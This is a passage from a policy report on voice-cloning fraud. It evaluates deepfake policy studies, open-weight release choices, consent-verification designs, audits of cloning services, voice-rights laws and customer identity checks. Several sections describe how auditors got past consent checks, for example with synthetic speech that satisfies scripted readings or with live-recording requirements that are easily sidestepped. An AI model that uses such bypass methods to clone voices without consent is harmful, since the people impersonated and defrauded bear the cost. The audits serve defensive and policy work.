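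Even a comparison group can mislead if offenders switch to targeting it. If two similar banks each have 100 frauds a month and one introduces a new check, its frauds might fall to 80 because ten are prevented and ten move to the other bank, which then has 110. A researcher who looked only at the first bank would conclude that the check prevented 20 frauds a month, and one who compared the two banks would conclude that it prevented 30. Researchers can detect this error only if they also look at the total across both banks, or at a group that offenders could not easily have switched to.

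### A before-and-after test of 22 deepfake policies

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to measure the effects of laws, platform rules and international agreements on deepfakes. They used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. The incidents include political fakes and sexual images as well as fraud, and they involve all kinds of deepfakes, not just cloned voices.

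The researchers first estimated how many incidents to expect each month, given public interest in deepfakes and the availability of tools. They measured interest by Google searches and availability by the popularity of eight open-source projects, two of them for voice cloning. For each of 22 policies and initiatives, they then compared how far incidents were above or below the expected number in the three months before and the three months after.

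Most of the changes were not statistically significant. The adjusted level of incidents fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policies in August 2020. The adjusted level rose by almost as much after Facebook launched a competition to detect deepfakes in December 2019. The researchers found no significant change after the November 2023 Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, or after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. They conclude that early action by a platform worked, and that broad frameworks fail because they cannot reach anonymous users of freely available software.

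The TikTok result is too fragile to support that conclusion. The database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, so a three-month window would contain about one incident at most. When the researchers searched for turning points, they dated the start of the decline to July 2020, a month before TikTok acted. The study also has no unaffected group for comparison. A wave of platform labelling rules that began in March 2024 produced no significant change.

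The data may not track the real number of incidents. Abraham and colleagues compared the same database with California's mandatory reports of collisions involving self-driving cars and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the monthly figures. Deepfakes have no comparable official record. The database also counts a demonstration video the same as a fraud that costs millions, so a fall in losses would not show up even if every case were included.

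Between February and September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period the researchers identified. After adjusting for available tools, the level was close to average because the tools had become much more popular. This adjusted level may be useful for judging how often people misuse a given tool, but a bank or police force needs to know how many people were defrauded, and that number can keep rising while the adjusted level falls.

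The results for the broad frameworks are weak evidence in the other direction, because neither framework had much chance of reducing fraud within the three months that the researchers examined. The Bletchley Declaration did not require anyone to block a call or a payment, and the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect six months after the law entered into force.

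## Restricting the release and hosting of model weights

A developer that has trained a voice-cloning model can publish the weights, publish them without the component that copies voices, keep them on its own servers and sell access through an API (an interface for customers' software), or withhold cloning. A developer that chooses one of the last three options can still publish the full weights later, but it can't recall them once people have downloaded copies.

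### What developers have chosen

Publishing a full voice cloning model no longer requires a large company. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (Arata and Kurihara, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter cloning model that anyone could download by April 2026. The two researchers started from a published language model and audio encoder, and trained on about 170,000 hours of speech from two existing collections.

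Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, published a text-to-speech model in July 2025 without the component needed to clone voices. The model takes its voice from a numerical representation of a ten-second recording. Kyutai (2025) supplied hundreds of recorded voices but withheld the encoder that makes new representations, to prevent abuse. Kyutai reports that people still downloaded the model about 151,000 times in one month, so many users seem to want a speech model even if it can't copy a voice of their choice. The French company Mistral took a similar approach in March 2026 with Voxtral TTS, which comes with 20 ready-made voices. According to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the software returns an error if a user gives the public version a recording to clone, because the encoder is missing.

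OpenAI withheld voice cloning at first. It developed Voice Engine, which can clone a voice from a 15-second recording, in late 2022 and used it in 2023 for the preset voices in ChatGPT and its API. In March 2024, it let a small group of partners try cloning. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) says that the partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and could not let their own users create voices. Three months later, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) announced that its GPT-4o model would also speak only in preset voices.

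OpenAI has since moved to selling access through its API. In October 2026, it offered custom voices made from recordings to "eligible customers", who had to go through its sales team and supply a recording of the speaker's consent. Any API customer could create an invented voice from a written description. xAI is less selective and lets people create up to 30 custom voices for free on its website, though only enterprise customers can create them through its API.

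On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. Eleven days later, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) announced that people had used the tool in unspecified ways that were inconsistent with its stated purpose, and that the company had removed the text-to-speech code. Volunteers had already made a backup on GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

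The weights stayed available too. Microsoft still links to a version with 1.5 billion parameters. It no longer offers the larger version, but in August 2026 copies were still on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Volunteers had adapted one of them, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, to work with a widely used software library. Another copy had only three downloads in a month, which is weak evidence of how many people already had the model. Microsoft's withdrawal probably put off some casual users, but it would have done little to stop a determined fraudster.

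### How good downloadable cloning is in late 2026

The effectiveness of any control on cloning services depends largely on the quality of open-weight models. If a fraudster can download an equally good model, a service's refusal delays him by only an afternoon.

Listeners in Mistral's tests preferred Voxtral to a commercial model, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, in 68.4% of voice cloning comparisons, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. This is limited evidence that open-weight models outperform commercial ones, because the public can't download the encoder that Voxtral needs for cloning. ElevenLabs also has a newer model, v4, and by October 2026 competitors were comparing their own models with it.

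A fully downloadable model did beat commercial speech on naturalness in a language with less commercial competition. *BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) adapted Chatterbox, an open English cloning model, to Bangladeshi Bangla with 520 hours of recordings. Twenty-four native speakers rated the results out of 5. BanglaBox averaged 4.56 for naturalness, compared with 4.27 for Google's Bangla speech and 4.76 for real people. Its clones scored 4.51 for similarity to the speaker, and 4.47 when the model had just five seconds of reference audio. However, the commercial systems in the test don't offer cloning in Bangla, so the test didn't compare BanglaBox with commercial cloning.

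Naturalness is also a poor guide to how well a clone deceives. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) presents a real-time dialogue model that can clone voices. Listeners comparing naturalness favoured ElevenLabs over Chroma by 57.2% to 24.4%, with the rest undecided, but the two were almost level on resemblance to the speaker, at 42.4% and 40.6%. Listeners also preferred ElevenLabs to the real recordings 46 times out of 50, so the voice they prefer isn't necessarily the better impersonation.

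The ranking of commercial services also depends on whether listeners judge quality or resemblance to the original speaker. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) reports that listeners preferred HeyGen's clones to those of ElevenLabs v4 as narrators in 61.5% of decided votes, but chose them as the closer match to the original speaker in only 43.1%. Cartesia's clones lost to ElevenLabs v4's on every aspect of quality but beat them on resemblance.

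None of these tests compares a downloadable cloning model with the best commercial services of late 2026. The services are probably still more polished and reliable. Their advantage in matching the target's voice looks smaller, and it may not matter much to a fraudster who needs only a few seconds of sobbing over a phone line, as in the Del Mastro case.

Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle to voice cloning. Kyutai's Pocket TTS, released in January 2026, has 100 million parameters and runs in real time on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* says that users who run it on their own machines can clone a voice from any audio sample. Kyutai therefore went from withholding voice cloning to releasing it in about six months.

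Some older open systems have to be trained on each new speaker. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, list three that need 30 seconds to 30 minutes of speech and ten minutes to two hours of training on one graphics processor. They put the cost of an ElevenLabs clone at about 73 cents. A fraudster therefore saves almost nothing by using an open model, and its attraction is that no company can see what he is doing.

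Even a modest gap in quality between open-weight and commercial models would make controls on cloning services more valuable. In the earlier invented example, a check at these services averted 4% of voice cloning fraud because offenders completed 90% of the blocked frauds with open-weight models. Suppose that clones from those models succeeded only 80% as often as commercial clones. Offenders would then complete 72% of the blocked frauds, and the same check would avert about 11% of all voice cloning fraud. Offenders might make up some of the difference by calling more people, and the benefit would shrink as open-weight models improved.

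### What hosting sites prohibit and remove

Hosting sites can remove a model even if its developer wants to keep it online. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, prohibits sexual or suggestive depictions of real people, but at the end of 2024 its rules did not clearly forbid a model of a real person made without consent. Card networks have since pressured the site. GitHub hosts much of the software behind deepfakes. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025), which studies sexual images, reports that a GitHub search for "deepfake" returned 7,200 projects. One face-swapping project has a stated policy of "zero tolerance" for sexual uses but no technical barrier to them.

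The closest measurement of what such rules achieve comes from a study of image models rather than voice models, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The researchers first collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", almost all of which were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. They then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face, but did not generate any images.

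Civitai had 34,439 models with the tag, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Uploaders added almost 2,400 more in December 2024 alone. Among the Stable Diffusion and Flux variants, 18% of those on Civitai and 4% of those on Hugging Face were made to depict an identifiable person, nearly always a woman. Hugging Face's stricter rule may explain part of the difference, but the researchers also selected models differently on the two sites. Despite the rule, they found 197 such models on Hugging Face, none of which mentioned the person's consent.

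Civitai did better with realistic depictions of children, which it bans outright. The researchers found no models made to generate them, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. Ding and Suresh point out that sexual images of children are illegal regardless of consent, whereas nobody can tell from an image of an adult whether she consented to it. A moderator has even less evidence of consent when reviewing a voice cloning model, because its user has not yet chosen whose voice to copy.

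Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders. This might considerably reduce the supply of image models, since about half of the 2,804 people who uploaded "Celebrity" models posted only one each, and the rest posted 96% of the total. But each of those models depicts a particular person, typically takes 20 or more pictures to make, and usually has the person's name on it. A modern voice cloning model can imitate people it wasn't specifically made for, so a host has no file with the victim's name to find. The host would have to remove the general model, which would also take it away from legitimate users, while fraudsters who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

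### Safeguards that come with the weights

Developers often attach conditions or technical protections to the models they publish. Few of these bind a user who doesn't want to be bound:

| Safeguard | Example | Who can enforce it after the download |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial licence | Voxtral TTS | The copyright holder, in court, against users it can identify |
| Ban on impersonation without consent | VibeVoice | The developer in theory, but hardly anyone if the user is anonymous |
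| Watermark or spoken disclaimer, on by default | VibeVoice | The person running the model |
| Record of what users generate | VibeVoice | Whoever runs the model |
| Missing cloning component | Kyutai's 2025 model | The developer, until somebody builds a substitute |

Microsoft tried several safeguards at once. In its original description of the larger model, which survives in the copy *VibeVoice*, Microsoft prohibits cloning a real person's voice for ransom or to get past a security check. It also promises to put a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark in every file, and to log requests to look for patterns of abuse. These measures could work on a website run by Microsoft, but a fraudster who runs the model on his own computer has no reason to keep the disclaimer or send Microsoft his logs.

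Kyutai decided against a watermark for its 2025 model because users of open software can easily switch one off, and because the existing watermarks it tried did not survive audio compression. Ahmed and colleagues kept the watermark that Chatterbox adds to all its output. This watermark may still help a platform recognise clips from people who don't think to remove it.

Licences have more effect on businesses. A cloning service that can be identified and sued has good reason not to build on a model whose licence forbids commercial use. The licence must also match what the speakers agreed to. The speakers whom Ahmed and colleagues recorded agreed only to non-commercial research use of their recordings, but the team published the recordings and the model under licences that allow commercial use, so a company that wanted to respect the speakers' wishes could easily miss them.

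### Whether delay buys useful time

Open models help people trying to prevent fraud. Hong and colleagues used three of them to generate 3,000 minutes of fake speech for tests of voice authentication, without needing a cloning company's permission. Open models can also serve languages that companies neglect. More than 230 million people speak Bangla, but Ahmed and colleagues knew of no open cloning system for the Bangladeshi variety before theirs. A disabled user who runs a model on her own computer can keep using it even if the company that made it closes or raises its prices.

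Some of these benefits don't require open weights, though. Doctors with access to OpenAI's limited preview restored a young patient's voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. But under such arrangements, the company decides which patients and hospitals get access.

OpenAI's caution doesn't seem to have kept voice cloning away from fraudsters. A magician had used ElevenLabs' software to make the fake Biden recording two months before OpenAI announced the Voice Engine preview in March 2024. HeyGen, one of OpenAI's early partners, had its own cloning system by October 2026. Wider access to Voice Engine might have led to more fraud, perhaps much more given how many people use OpenAI's products, but there is no way to measure that.

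Delaying a model's release helps only until someone else releases a comparable model, and only if people use the time to prepare. In 2024 OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication for account access. A year's delay would have helped a bank that needed that long to make the change, but a parent who had never heard of voice cloning would have been no safer when the delay ended.

Delaying a release is more useful when the new model would be a large improvement on what people can already download. On Civitai, uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December 44% of the Flux add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues examined there depicted real people. Older image generators had been available for years, so the release of a better one may well have mattered. Another English voice-cloning model of ordinary quality would add little to what fraudsters already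 have.

Bangla was different before October 2026, because there was no obvious substitute. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise uses such as screen readers, audiobooks and spoken news, which mostly need good Bangla speech, not the ability to copy a particular person. They could have published a set of ready-made voices and left out the encoder, as Kyutai did. But BanglaBox uses Chatterbox's encoder unchanged, which Chatterbox's developer had already published.

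## Verifying that the speaker consented

Consent verification is a technical check that a speaker has agreed to be cloned, so that a cloning service can refuse to copy anyone who hasn't. If it worked at every service, none of them would clone people like Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, who never gave anyone permission to copy her voice. It has no effect on frauds that use invented voices or open-weight models.

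Many services skip the check and rely on self-attestation, the user's own unchecked statement that he or she has the right to clone a voice. Usually this is a ticked box. Other services require some contribution from the speaker. From weakest to strongest, the main designs are:

| Design | What it proves | What it costs an honest user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The user claimed to have permission | A few seconds | Fraudsters lie |
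| Live recording | Somebody made a recording during the session | A few minutes at a microphone; old recordings are no use | The sound need not come from the speaker |
| Scripted consent statement, matched to the voice sample | A voice like the one in the sample spoke words of consent | The speaker has to be available and able to read aloud | Synthetic speech can satisfy it, and fixed wording leaves plenty of time to prepare |
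| Fresh random script with speaker matching | A voice like the one in the sample spoke an unpredictable sentence within minutes | As above, plus a biometric comparison and an occasional wrong rejection | Synthetic speech can still satisfy it, with less time to prepare |
| Human review | A member of staff saw evidence of permission | Paperwork, waiting and possibly a higher price | Staff can miss a forged document or believe a false story |

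### How the stricter designs work

PatientDesk AI has described its check for Alania-2, the Turkish speech system, in unusual detail. Saygili and colleagues explain that anyone who orders a fine-tuned clone must get the speaker to do a live reading:

1. The website shows a random sentence, drawn from about three million combinations, and the speaker has 15 minutes to read it aloud.
2. Speech recognition software confirms that the speaker said the right words.
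3. Other software compares the reading with the recordings that the user uploaded. If the similarity score is below 0.45, the service refuses to make the clone.

The researchers tested that threshold on 13 people who had agreed to take part. It rejected 0.5% of same-speaker pairs and accepted 0.45% of different-speaker pairs. The first figure is uncertain because the test had only 84 same-speaker pairs. A single rejection would have been 1.2% of them, so 0.5% is presumably an estimate from a fitted curve. Still, honest speakers seem unlikely to have much trouble passing.

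The impostors in this test were other real people, but a fraudster is more likely to use synthetic speech in the target's voice. Alania-2's instant clones averaged 0.66 for similarity to the people they copied. If the check uses the same scale, the average clone would easily pass. PatientDesk AI prevents its own model from being used this way by refusing to generate any sentence currently serving as a test, but it cannot control what other companies' models generate.

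A larger gap is that the live reading applies only to fine-tuned clones. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the user's statement is the only safeguard against misuse of instant clones, and they plan to add a live check. ElevenLabs made a similar distinction in 2024, when it required a "voice CAPTCHA" for its professional version at $99 a month but only a ticked box for the $5 version. Guarding the most accurate clones most carefully makes some sense, but a fraudster may never need the professional version, because the clones that fooled listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues came from ElevenLabs' instant tool.

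Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) offers developers a free demonstration of what it calls a voice consent gate. For each session, a language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to read aloud. One says that the speaker agrees to the use of their voice and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday topic, such as the weather, and adds a wider range of speech sounds. Once speech recognition confirms that the speaker has read both sentences, the cloning model copies the voice from the recording of them.

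With this design, a fraudster can't have one person read the consent statement and then upload a recording of somebody else, because the model clones the voice that reads the statement. Hugging Face recommends accepting sound only from a microphone, but admits that the gate isn't foolproof, because another speech system could generate the required words. Developers can also alter the code, for example to let a speaker consent to the use of older recordings. The gate therefore helps an honest developer build a responsible product, but a dishonest developer can remove it.

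HeyGen requires verified consent from the person whose voice its customers clone, and lets that person have the voice removed at any time, according to *HeyGen Voice*. Removal helps somebody who agreed to one project and later finds the clone in another, but only if they learn about the clone. HeyGen's account of its safeguards gives no error rates or numbers of refusals.

Human review is rarer. Respeecher, which sells mainly to film and game producers, has customers fill in a contact form about whose voice they want and why, and both sides sign an agreement before any cloning begins. The company warns that the work may be expensive, so someone who wants to narrate a few short videos will probably go elsewhere. Review is still the best option for a patient who can no longer speak, because a reviewer could look at a letter from her hospital and accept her old recordings.

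### Three audits and a later complaint

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published the best-known audit in March 2025. Brookman (2025), its director of technology policy, described the method to the US Senate in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. Researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio with six free or cheap services. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, all of which relied on self-attestation. Descript and Resemble AI had put up more obstacles.

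Accounts of Resemble's check differ. Brookman says the customer had to speak a specific phrase, while NBC Miami says the customer had to record in real time, a requirement Consumer Reports easily got around. NBC therefore counts five of the six services as easy to bypass. It calls Descript's consent statement "somewhat effective" because the statement is hard to fake without another cloning service.

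Two earlier audits reached similar results. Proof News's *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* (June 2024) reported on eight services, most with some free features. Only Respeecher seemed to have a process for verifying permission. Descript and Veed used speech recognition to check that the user had read a script, but Proof News got past both checks.

For *Attack of the Voice Clones*, a 2024 study of election disinformation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 240 tests on six voice-cloning tools, asking for false statements in the voices of eight politicians. The tools produced convincing audio in 193 tests, or about 80%, according to the group's announcement, *Leading AI voice-cloning tools ‘easily manipulated’ to produce convincing election disinformation*.

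ElevenLabs refused to clone the voices of the five American and British politicians but accepted the three from continental Europe, according to Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024). The other five tools cloned all eight. If the researchers divided their tests evenly, ElevenLabs' refusals account for 25 of the 47 failures. A list of forbidden voices can therefore work well for the people on it. However, ElevenLabs' list then covered only candidates for president or prime minister in two countries, and no company could compile a list of every private individual.

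The three audits cover ten services between them:

| Service | 2024 audits | Consumer Reports, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation, with some politicians blocked | Self-attestation |
| Speechify | A policy, but no sign of enforcement | Self-attestation |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Self-attestation |
| Lovo | Self-attestation, with an optional form for the speaker's contact details | Self-attestation |
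| Descript | Scripted reading | Scripted consent statement |
| Veed | Scripted reading | Not tested |
| Invideo AI | Scripted reading | Not tested |
| Resemble AI | Not tested | Live recording or a specific phrase |
| VoCloner | No consent requirement | Not tested |
| Respeecher | Human review | Not tested |

Consumer Reports deliberately chose companies with a range of practices, so its finding that four of six lacked a check doesn't mean that two thirds of all services, let alone two thirds of all clones, lack one. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Descript appear in all three audits, which makes the audits less independent than they look. The audits are more useful as a record of particular companies than as an estimate of market shares. The four companies that relied on self-attestation in 2025 had shown little sign of improvement since the previous year.

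At least one of those companies still had serious weaknesses in 2026. In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, filed a complaint about Speechify with state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, helped test the service. Their *Draft Complaint* (2026) says that Speechify now showed users a script to read, a step Consumer Reports had not mentioned, but accepted speech that didn't match it. The only other safeguard was a box to tick and a space for a name.

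The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify required users to tick a box confirming that the voice they submitted was not a celebrity's or politician's, while advertising on its website that customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds". The complaint is an advocate's case against one company and doesn't include how many attempts failed. But if the description is accurate, an auditor who only noted that Speechify had a scripted reading would have greatly overestimated how well the company verified consent.

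### The weakest supplier

Proof News and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both found that a voice clone made on a service with weak safeguards could pass a stricter competitor's scripted checks. Callum Hood, the Center's head of research, concluded that a few vulnerable tools make all the others more vulnerable.

Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, told Proof News that this scenario was unrealistic, because someone who already has a clone gains nothing by making it again elsewhere. That is mostly right, although the second service might offer better sound or extra features. It also means that Veed's check does little to protect the person whose voice was copied, because the fraudster doesn't need to use Veed.

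The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 illustrates this. The magician used ElevenLabs's software to make it. By the time the Center published its tests in May, ElevenLabs was refusing to clone Biden's voice, but the other five tools still allowed it. If ElevenLabs had refused in January, the magician would have lost some time and perhaps some audio quality, but would probably have found another supplier before the primary.

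An invented example shows how much the last service to adopt a consent check can matter. Suppose five commercial cloning services each carry a fifth of the cloning fraud committed with such services. Four of them adopt a perfect consent check, and offenders complete 95% of the blocked frauds using the fifth. The four checks together avert 0.8 × 1 × 0.05, or 4%, of the fraud. If the fifth service also adopts the check, offenders have only open-weight models left, with which they complete 70% of the blocked frauds. The five checks then avert 1 × 1 × 0.3, or 30%. The fifth service's adoption adds 26 percentage points, although it carried only a fifth of the fraud at the start.

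The example is exaggerated, since no check is perfect and some offenders will give up after one refusal. Even so, a company that acts alone loses customers, while most of the benefit depends on whether its rivals act too. Voluntary adoption is therefore likely to stall with the companies that gain most from staying lax.

PatientDesk AI's refusal to generate its own test sentences would be much more useful if other services also refused to generate them. Other companies would struggle to recognise random sentences, but they could easily recognise a standard consent phrase like the one in Hugging Face's design. If every major service refused to generate that phrase in a cloned voice, a fraudster would need an open-weight model to fake it. As Keynejad pointed out, a fraudster who could do that would already have a working clone, so the agreement would mainly protect services whose clones are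 noticeably better than those made with downloadable models.

### Laws that give a person rights over their voice

A law can bind companies that won't act voluntarily. China's rules on deep synthesis, its term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, took effect in January 2023. A provider that lets users edit voices or faces must prompt them to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The provider only has to prompt users, so a notice beside a tick box might be enough. Consent is legally required, but the rules don't require a live reading or any other proof of it.

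According to Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people against strangers who clone their voices and profit from them. The Act, in force since July 2024, also allows claims against suppliers of tools whose main purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general cloning service can answer such a claim by saying that most of its customers are narrators and video makers. The complaint against Speechify alleges violations of the ELVIS Act and of digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State.

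The proposed NO FAKES bill would give Americans a national property right over AI replicas of themselves and create a takedown procedure for unauthorised copies, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Senate Holds Hearing On AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* described several bills in Congress on deepfakes, impersonation and fraud. A takedown procedure suits a fake advert that stays online for weeks, but it doesn't help someone who receives a phone call, because the call ends before anyone could send a notice.

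Courts have mostly dealt with voices as professional assets. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors accused Lovo of selling clones of their voices made from recordings they had supplied for other purposes. A federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims in July 2025 but let claims under state law proceed, including claims that Lovo used their voices without consent. The following month, a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using an AI imitation of the actor who dubs Bruce Willis into German. The court based the sum on what a licence would have cost.

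Neither case involved a scam call or a stolen payment. A licence fee is also an odd remedy for fraud. Del Mastro's daughter didn't lose the chance to sell her voice, and the money that went to Mexico was her mother's. A right over one's voice belongs to the person copied, who may have lost no money, and the person who did lose money may have no claim under it. Either way, the offender is often anonymous or abroad.

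Prosecutors and regulators can already use other laws against the fraud itself. Neither the FCC's fine nor New Hampshire's prosecution of Steve Kramer relied on Biden's right to control his own voice. Voice rights could add the most when the fraudster is out of reach but the company that made the clone is not.

British law offers less protection. The law firm CMS's *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026) explains that nobody in the UK has a general right to own their voice. People must rely on a mix of copyright, data protection, trademarks and passing off (a claim against someone who trades on another's reputation). Passing off is expensive to pursue and probably available only to the very famous. The British government has promised a consultation. CMS mentions a report that France, Italy, the Netherlands and Denmark already have effective laws.

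American consumer protection law avoids the question of who owns a voice. Consumer Reports, in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, argued that services with minimal safeguards might already be breaking it. The complaint against Speechify develops the argument in two parts:

- **Unfairness.** A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The people whose voices Speechify's users clone may never have heard of the company, so they can't avoid the risk, while a better check would cost little.
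- **Deception.** A script prompt gives customers the impression that the company verifies consent. If the software doesn't check what they say, that impression is false.

Speechify might invoke Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The complaint argues that the shield doesn't apply because Speechify's software generates the audio itself. If regulators or courts accept that argument, it would affect every cloning service. Under the deception argument, however, a company with no script would perversely be less exposed than one with a poor script, so raising standards depends mostly on the unfairness argument.

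Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice* asked the FTC to investigate companies that facilitate voice cloning scams and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. Such a rule would apply to both lax and careful services, but only those the FTC can reach. A service based abroad could remain the weakest supplier.

### Whether the checks have reduced fraud

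None of the audits counts frauds, but cloned speech has succeeded against scripted checks, which suggests that these checks rarely stop a determined offender. They may work considerably better against an impulsive offender who tries the first website he finds.

Company data could narrow this down. In April 2026, Senator Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed for the Joint Economic Committee, asking how they verify consent. She also asked ElevenLabs how many users and attempts it had caught breaking its rules on non-consensual cloning, and how many of those it had detected before the clone existed. The timing matters because someone who already has the audio can use it even if the company closes the account the next day. The numbers would still count only blocked attempts.

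A stronger test would use the fact that companies adopt checks at different times. Researchers would collect recordings of scam calls and work out which service had generated each voice, as Pindrop did for the Biden recording. If a service's share fell after it introduced a check, while the shares of services without one stayed level or rose, the check probably kept some offenders away. Researchers would then need to find out whether the total number of cloned calls had also fallen or the offenders had just switched services.

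That total is the hardest part to obtain because victims rarely record the calls. Banks and large employers might be a better place to start, since many already record their phone lines and could keep suspicious calls for analysis.

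## Identifying customers and monitoring their use

A cloning service that can't be sure whether a speaker consented can still identify its customer and monitor what the customer does with the voice. A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes a customer's identity before or during service. It may deter offenders or help investigators find them later.

### Deterring offenders and tracing them

Requiring customers to show a passport deters people who expect consequences. Someone living under their own name in the victim's country has much more to lose by showing one than a worker in a scam centre abroad, especially if the worker uses someone else's passport.

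Tracing works only if someone has a recording of the call, investigators can identify the service that made the voice, the service's records lead to the offender, and the police can reach that person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recording exists for 20% of frauds, investigators identify the service in 80% of those cases, the account leads to the real offender in half of them, and the police can reach 30% of those offenders. The police would then catch the offender in 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.4%, of frauds. A flawless identity check would double that to 4.8%. Recording twice as many calls would have the same effect without requiring customers to prove their identity.

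Even when a customer gives their real name, they may only be helping someone else. ElevenLabs' records for the fake Biden robocall would presumably have led to the magician who made the recording, and only he could have named Steve Kramer, the man he made it for. ElevenLabs banned the account, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*, but the calls had already gone out. Phone records led to Kramer anyway.

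### Four levels of identity check

Most of the companies in the Consumer Reports audit did little to learn who their customers were, as Senator Hassan's letters for the Joint Economic Committee point out. The checks that AI companies use fall roughly into four levels:

| Level | Example | What an offender needs to pass | Which honest users it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Opening a Speechify account | Another email address | Almost nobody |
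| Payment card | Speechify Studio's paid plans | A stolen or borrowed card | People who have no card or can't afford the plan |
| Identity document | Checks on some OpenAI and Anthropic users | A forged, stolen or rented identity | People without accepted documents, or with good reason to stay anonymous |
| Approved use | Microsoft's MAI-Voice-2 | A convincing application | Individuals and small producers who can't satisfy the reviewer |

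The Consumer Federation of America alleges in its complaint about Speechify that customers can open an account under any name, which leaves no trail to a real person. Customers who pay probably do leave a trail, because a card payment creates a record, although a stolen card leads to the wrong person. The free plan of Speechify Studio, the company's product for creators, excludes voice cloning. The cheapest plan that includes it costs $19 a month, but the complaint says that Speechify always charges for a full year, so the real price is about $228. A fraudster who hopes to take thousands from someone like Deborah Del Mastro could easily afford that.

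Some general AI companies ask for identity documents. OpenAI occasionally requires a government-issued ID and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says the company may still ban customers who pass its check, since a document can confirm their name but not their intentions.

Microsoft reviews customers before they can clone a voice with MAI-Voice-2, a model it launched in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), the customer applies for access, waits for approval, and then uploads the speaker's recorded statement of consent and 5 to 60 seconds of sample audio. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) claims that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible", but neither document reports how many applicants Microsoft has refused or how the consent check performed in tests.

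An application form probably deters impulsive offenders. The model is worth guarding because in Microsoft's listening tests, 45.5% of listeners preferred its speech and 44% preferred real recordings. However, anyone Microsoft turns away can still download VibeVoice, a model whose weights Microsoft published in 2025.

OpenAI limits each approved customer to 20 voices cloned from recordings. It lets some customers opt out of having their data stored when they generate live speech in a finished voice, but not when they create the voice. OpenAI could therefore know who created a clone but have no record of what it was used to say.

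### Forged and rented identities

Banks have much more experience than cloning services in checking customers' identities, but organised groups still get accounts for stolen money, as in the Fideuram theft and, allegedly, the American case. Launderers can open accounts with stolen or forged documents, or pay people with clean records to lend their accounts. Neither case can show how much more laundering there would be without identity checks.

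Cloning services would probably find it harder than financial institutions do to identify their customers. A fraudster may need a cloning account for only ten minutes, whereas a launderer needs an account that lasts until the money has arrived and left. Renting an identity for such a short time is cheap. Forgery has also become easier. In *The AI Deception Machine*, Winters (2026) told the US Senate that mainstream image generators can produce convincing fake IDs in seconds.

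An ID check burdens honest customers whether or not it stops any fraudsters. A woman hiding from a violent former partner might want a synthetic voice so that nobody can identify her, and a satirist in an authoritarian country might want one for similar reasons. A company that stores passports next to voice samples also creates a collection that fraudsters would want to steal.

For some people, an identity check is easier than a consent check. A service could let a patient who can no longer speak show a passport instead of doing a live reading, and require no extra checks for customers who use only its ready-made voices.

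### What a service can see its customers doing

Once a customer has an account, the service can examine the voices they upload, the scripts they type and how much speech they generate. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) is one of the fuller published descriptions of such monitoring.

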